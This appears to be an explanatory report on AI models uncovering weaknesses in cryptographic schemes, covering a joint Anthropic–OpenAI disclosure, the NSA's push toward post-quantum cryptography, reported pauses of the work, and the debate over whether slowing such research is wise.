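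HAWK is one of many post-quantum schemes, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that this is about the best time for AI to have become good at breaking ciphers. The world is still choosing and adopting the new schemes, so a weakness found now is much easier to deal with than one found after everyone has switched. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that the schemes rely on.

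Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that help to secure the internet. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, patching one program can't remove them. They don't affect the official US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

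The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US, urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei reports that the administration asked companies to stop this work, but that it is unclear whether all of them complied. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One source said Anthropic had been holding back since October. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but says the companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to keep their models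 from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

On November 30, Anthropic also published new research about lattices, the mathematical structures behind many post-quantum schemes. Publishing it is compatible with a pause if the work was already finished or the NSA's request did not cover it. The company says this research is unrelated to the weaknesses it reported privately.

The main argument for a pause is that somebody could steal the results. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could use stolen work to make progress on breaking encryption. A pause leaves less to steal while organizations replace the old cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thinks the government is right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results.

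Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts caution about publishing dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies, so slowing honest researchers would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses first. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her reputation or her interests.

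The case against a pause is strongest if rivals are only months behind, because a pause would then give up early warnings in exchange for little extra secrecy. AISI's study doesn't show whether they are, since solving security exercises is very different from finding new mathematics. Goldwasser distinguishes research from publication, but an unpublished result can still be stolen. Whether to pause depends partly on how well the companies can protect their findings, which outsiders can't easily judge.

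The NSA is considering longer-lasting rules, according to the Reuters report. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see significant findings first. Companies might also have to limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses in ciphers. That last rule would run into the same ambiguity as other security requests, because designers test new ciphers by trying to break them. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s, the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.
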